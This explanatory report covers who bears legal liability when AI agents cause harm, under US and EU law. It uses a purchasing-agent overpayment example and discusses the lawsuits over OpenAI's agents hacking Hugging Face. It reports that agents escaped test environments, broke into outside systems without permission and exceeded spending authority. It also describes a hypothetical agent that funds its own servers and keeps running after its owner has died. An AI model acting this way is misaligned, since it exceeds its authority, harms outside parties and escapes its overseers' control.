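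When thousands of agents interact, no company can follow all the exchanges. Tomašev and colleagues say that central oversight may then be impossible, and that accountability is hard to track when many parties contribute to an outcome. They propose controlled markets for agents, separate from the open internet and the real financial system. People would check outputs such as payments before they took effect outside the market. The company running the market would be responsible for its rules. Checking every payment would remove much of the benefit of using agents, though, so the market would probably need to exempt small ones.

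Some agents may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there may be no person left to hold responsible. The agent might also rely on open-source code written by so many contributors that blaming any of them would make little sense.

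Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from maritime law. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind other companies. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would only need a stable identity, through a public register or a cryptographic key, so that others could find it and impose consequences. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent is conscious.

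But a ship can be in only one port at a time, whereas an agent can copy itself to another server and may have almost no money to seize. A register would help with agents whose owners are willing to enter them, but those are the least likely to become untraceable. For the rest, victims and regulators can turn to whoever rents the agent its servers or holds its money. These providers may not have created the agent or known what it was doing, but they can shut it down, and once they have been told about the harm, they can no longer say that they didn't foresee more of it.

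## Legal liability and regulatory duties

To decide who pays for the overpayment, a court would first ask whether the manufacturer can prove a specific kind of claim against a specific defendant, rather than divide blame among the five parties. A party that deserves much of the blame may owe nothing, because no claim covers the loss or a contract excludes liability for it.

The manufacturer's easiest claim is against the supplier, because someone who pays money by mistake can generally demand it back without showing that the recipient did anything wrong. This resolves most mistaken payments. Harder questions arise if, for example, the supplier has gone bankrupt and the manufacturer has to find someone else to cover the $68,000 it overpaid.

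### Contract, negligence and product liability

Under US law, the manufacturer could try three kinds of claim against the companies that built the purchasing team.

| Claim | What the manufacturer must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The vendor broke a promise, and this caused the loss | Limits in the contract, and no contract with the model's developer |
| Negligence | The defendant owed it a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused the loss | Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses |
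| Product liability | A defect in the product caused an injury or damaged other property | There was no injury or property damage |

The contract claim depends on what the vendor promised. If the vendor promised that the program handles invoices in any currency, the misreading is a breach however careful the vendor was. If the vendor promised only that the program "assists" with invoices, there may be no breach.

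Negligence depends on how careful the defendant was. US judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The currency check imagined earlier would cost the vendor $10,000 a year and prevent $34,000 in losses, so leaving it out looks careless.

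The probability in this formula is the one a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand, so the standard rises as more incidents become known. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that cyberattacks by AI agents will come to count as foreseeable, and that companies using agents will have to show reasonable protective measures. But a business that has lost only money usually has to rely on its contract, so the manufacturer's negligence claim would probably fail.

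Product liability is better suited to physical harm. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, lists three arguments a claimant could use: the agent's design was defective, it lacked adequate safeguards, or its developers failed to warn users about its limits. Florida's attorney general has used this approach against OpenAI. But an influential summary of US law, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, describes products as "tangible personal property", and courts disagree about whether software qualifies.

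The manufacturer is unlikely to recover the money from its bank. Under most US states' rules for business transfers, a customer normally bears the loss from its own mistaken payment order, unless the customer and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors and only the customer followed it.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent can bind the principal to contracts and owes the principal duties such as loyalty and obedience. A computer program can't agree to anything or owe a duty, so the American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

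The difference matters when an agent exceeds its authority. Suppose a human buyer with a $20,000 limit had ordered $78,000 of goods. The manufacturer might not be bound by the order if the supplier had known about the limit, and if it was bound, it could sue the buyer. When software exceeds the limit, the manufacturer has nobody to sue in the buyer's place. A court would probably treat the transfer as the manufacturer's own act, much as if the clerk had typed the amount herself. According to PYMNTS, courts are likely to ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorized its conduct.

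Mukherjee and Chang describe a more limited kind of liability in Roman law. Slaves were not legal persons but could do business with a fund their master gave them. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but liable for others only up to the value of the fund. Neither US nor EU law limits operators' liability in this way just because they restricted their agents' budget.

A company can be the legal agent of its customer. In a case against the human-resources software company Workday, a court let discrimination claims proceed on an agency theory. PYMNTS describes Workday's screening tool as the agent of the employers that used it, but a tool can't be a legal agent, so the theory works only if Workday itself is the agent. Under this theory, a vendor whose program makes decisions for its customers could be directly liable to the people those decisions affect.

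### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Every company behind the purchasing team did at least one of these things.

The law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove negligence, breach of contract or some other claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. If a California court heard the overpayment case, the vendor couldn't defend itself by arguing that the orchestrator had accepted the figure on its own, but it could argue that the manufacturer had set the payment limit far too high.

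AB 316 allows the vendor to argue that it could not have foreseen that the orchestrator would create an agent with full payment powers. But this argument relies on the same fact as the forbidden autonomy defense, that the orchestrator acted on its own. Judges will have to decide how much of that defense to allow when it is presented as an argument about foreseeability.

### How contracts move the risk

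The outcome of most of these disputes between businesses will depend on the contract. Software contracts commonly provide the program "as is", exclude indirect losses and limit the seller's total liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. They may also require the customer to check the output and to compensate the seller if outsiders sue over the customer's use.

Suppose the manufacturer pays 24,000 dollars a year for the purchasing program under a contract with such a limit. Even if it proves that the vendor broke a promise, it recovers at most 24,000 of the 68,000 dollars it lost. The vendor may have a similar contract with the model's developer, so each contract leaves more of the risk with the company closest to the payment. An employer could try to recover the loss from the clerk, but employment law often prevents this.

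A contract can divide the risk only between the parties who signed it. According to PYMNTS's summary of the law firm's position, such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also refuse to enforce a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

Anthropic warned investors about this uncertainty. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that, according to the company's share prospectus, it could face large and unpredictable claims if agents cause harm while acting for users, and its contracts might not protect it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing, including the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

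According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic went further in an amended version of November 10, writing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. This is the account of the Fund, which is suing Anthropic and four other AI companies.

Companies must disclose risks before selling shares and tend to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings are not predictions or admissions of liability. But if a leading developer doubts that its contracts will keep liability with its customers, the customers can't be sure of it either.

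### Duties under the EU's AI Act

If the manufacturer were in Germany instead, it would be subject to the EU's AI Act, which gives companies duties according to their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. Here the vendor is the provider, the manufacturer is the deployer, and the model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. A provider based elsewhere also has to comply if it sells its system in the EU.

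The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, policing, and deciding whether individuals get credit. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and test it for accuracy and security. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report serious problems.

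A high-risk system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and let the provider and deployer monitor how the system works. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these rules would not require logging for the purchasing team. They would if the manufacturer used the same agents to rank job applicants. If the vendor had sold the program only for purchasing, the manufacturer would also become its provider for the new purpose and take on all of a provider's duties. An operator that lets an orchestrator take on any task could end up with a high-risk use that nobody decided on.

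A log that complies with the Act may still contain too little information for an investigation. The Act specifies what the logs are for but doesn't require them to include every model request, tool result and message between agents, which a replay would need. It also doesn't require a record of which agent created which.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as toys. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models.

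Under the EU's AI Act, a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems will face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. The Act doesn't give people a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so compensation depends on national law and the EU's rules on defective products.

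### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. The revised directive explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A substantial modification to an earlier product, which can be a software update, can make it count as a new product.

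A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court judging this can consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

The directive would not help the manufacturer even if the company were in Germany. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover property used only for business, or a purely financial loss such as the overpayment. The manufacturer would have to rely on its contract and German law, although German courts are stricter than US courts about standard terms that limit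 a seller's liability.

Suppose, though, that the vendor also sells a household version that pays bills and files receipts, and a family's team of agents deletes 15 years of photographs. The family could claim against the vendor for the lost data. The model's developer might be liable too. A component's maker is responsible if the component made the product defective, and a rented model that the product can't work without probably counts as a component. If both companies are liable, the family can demand the full sum from either, and neither can use its terms of service to exclude or limit the claim.

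### How a missing log could decide a case

The family knows that the photographs disappeared while the agents were working, but not why. The vendor suspects that someone told the agents to free up disk space. The trace would show whether the vendor is right. If the trace is missing, the effect under the directive would depend on why it is missing.

If the vendor has the trace but won't hand it over, the family can ask the court to order disclosure. The family must first present enough facts to make its claim plausible. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. If the vendor still refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. The vendor can try to disprove both presumptions, but it has little evidence for doing so without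 the trace.

If the vendor never kept a trace, it has nothing to disclose, so this presumption might not apply. Under the directive's preamble, courts should also presume a defect when a product lacks a legally required means of logging, provided the requirement was meant to protect against the damage that occurred. The law is unlikely to require logging in a household filing program, but the family could still argue that technical complexity makes its case excessively difficult to prove. If the court agrees, the family need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely for the court to presume it.

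A trace can also help the vendor's defense. If it shows that someone in the family wrote "delete everything older than 2015", the vendor can argue that the program worked as it should.

US courts have no equivalent set of presumptions, so the manufacturer in the overpayment case would have to prove its own claim. If the vendor's harness had deleted the trace after 30 days, the manufacturer might be unable to show that the price checker had misread the currency, and the vendor could blame the manufacturer's settings. The missing trace could therefore defeat the claim in the United States, although it could help the claimant in Germany.

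Deleting records can also have consequences in US courts, but usually only if the company should already have expected a lawsuit. A federal judge can then order measures to repair the harm to the other side, but may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company only if it intended to keep them from its opponent. Claimants therefore often demand early that the other side preserve its records. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep everything related to the Hugging Face attack, and Forkast reports that their letter warned of sanctions if it didn't.

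The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs can also be too short for a lawsuit. Under the directive, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that lawfully deletes its logs after six months might have no evidence to defend itself when a claim arrives two years later.

### The public-interest suit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face has led to lawsuits by other parties. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic можуть опинитися під судом через атаки ШІ* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he didn't intend to sue, although he thought companies should answer for such incidents. It also cites lawyers who said there was almost no case law on the subject.

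The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29, 2026. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A plaintiff can cite a violation of another statute as the unlawful practice, and LASST cites California's law against unauthorized computer access.

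LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this, either knowingly or through willful blindness. The second allegation seems stronger, because an AI agent's knowledge probably doesn't count in law, whereas a company can be responsible for what its employees know. To support the claim, LASST says that OpenAI disabled safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended.

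Private claimants under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. Claimants can't get damages, and LASST is asking for an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorized access to computers and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm.

Lotz's report includes no response from OpenAI to the suit. The case was still at an early stage in early December, with no reported ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

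### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same Unfair Competition Law and adds a claim of public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air or safe streets. California governments have used the claim against makers of lead paint. The claim suits cases where the direct victim doesn't want to sue, because the state can sue on behalf of the public.

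Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. Whether the attack was foreseeable would also matter in an ordinary negligence case, because AB 316 still lets defendants contest foreseeability.

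Bonta says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in question, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The penalties may matter least, because the law allows up to $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 80 violations would cost at most $200,000, although a court might count every person OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

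OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will continue to work with the attorney general's office.

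OpenAI announced in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the attack is not in dispute. The claims that the company knew enough to prevent it, misled the public and withheld information it had to provide are still allegations, and no court is reported to have ruled on them. Even if California won on every claim, the case would not settle how to divide compensation among a developer, an operator and a user, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents and the state isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

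### When the agents have different owners

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. A bill announced on October 1 by US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. The bill would help less if several companies' agents contributed to the harm and no single agent caused it.

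Existing law partly covers the case of the billing agent that changed its record to US dollars after the manufacturer's price checker asked about the total. Nearly every US state has a statute under which two companies' programs can form a contract even if no human saw the terms. But the statute's special protection against errors is for an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with a program. When two programs mislead each other, a court has to apply the general law of mistake. In this case, the purchase order would probably still show that the price was in Hong Kong dollars, so the supplier would have to return the difference.

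Harm to an outsider is the harder case. The AI Act, the Product Liability Directive and AB 316 do not define when agents from different companies count as one team, or make each company liable for what the whole team did. Under the directive, an injured person can demand full compensation from either maker if both products were defective. If each product was safe enough on its own and only their interaction caused the harm, the person would have to show that at least one maker should have expected that interaction.

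The AI Act assigns duties for each system separately. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, but the owners of two agents that interact online may have no agreement. The Act does not require these owners to use matching identifiers or keep a joint log, so each might have a lawful log of half the conversation but be unable to link it to the other half.

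AB 316 stops a company from blaming an AI's autonomy but still lets it blame another company. It is unclear whether a company could blame another company's agent without showing that the other company did something wrong. If it could, each company might blame the other's agent, which would restore the defense that the law removed.

In March 2026, a federal court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts, although the customers had asked it to. PYMNTS reports that the agent also needed Amazon's permission, and that the case had gone to an appeals court by June. If the ruling stands, an agent may lack authority to enter another company's system even when its delegation chain correctly leads back to a user.

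According to PYMNTS, disputes over chains of agents from different vendors "have not fully arrived yet". Until courts decide some of these disputes, companies whose agents regularly deal with each other can settle the main points in a contract, including which document sets the price, who pays for an error and how long each side keeps its log.
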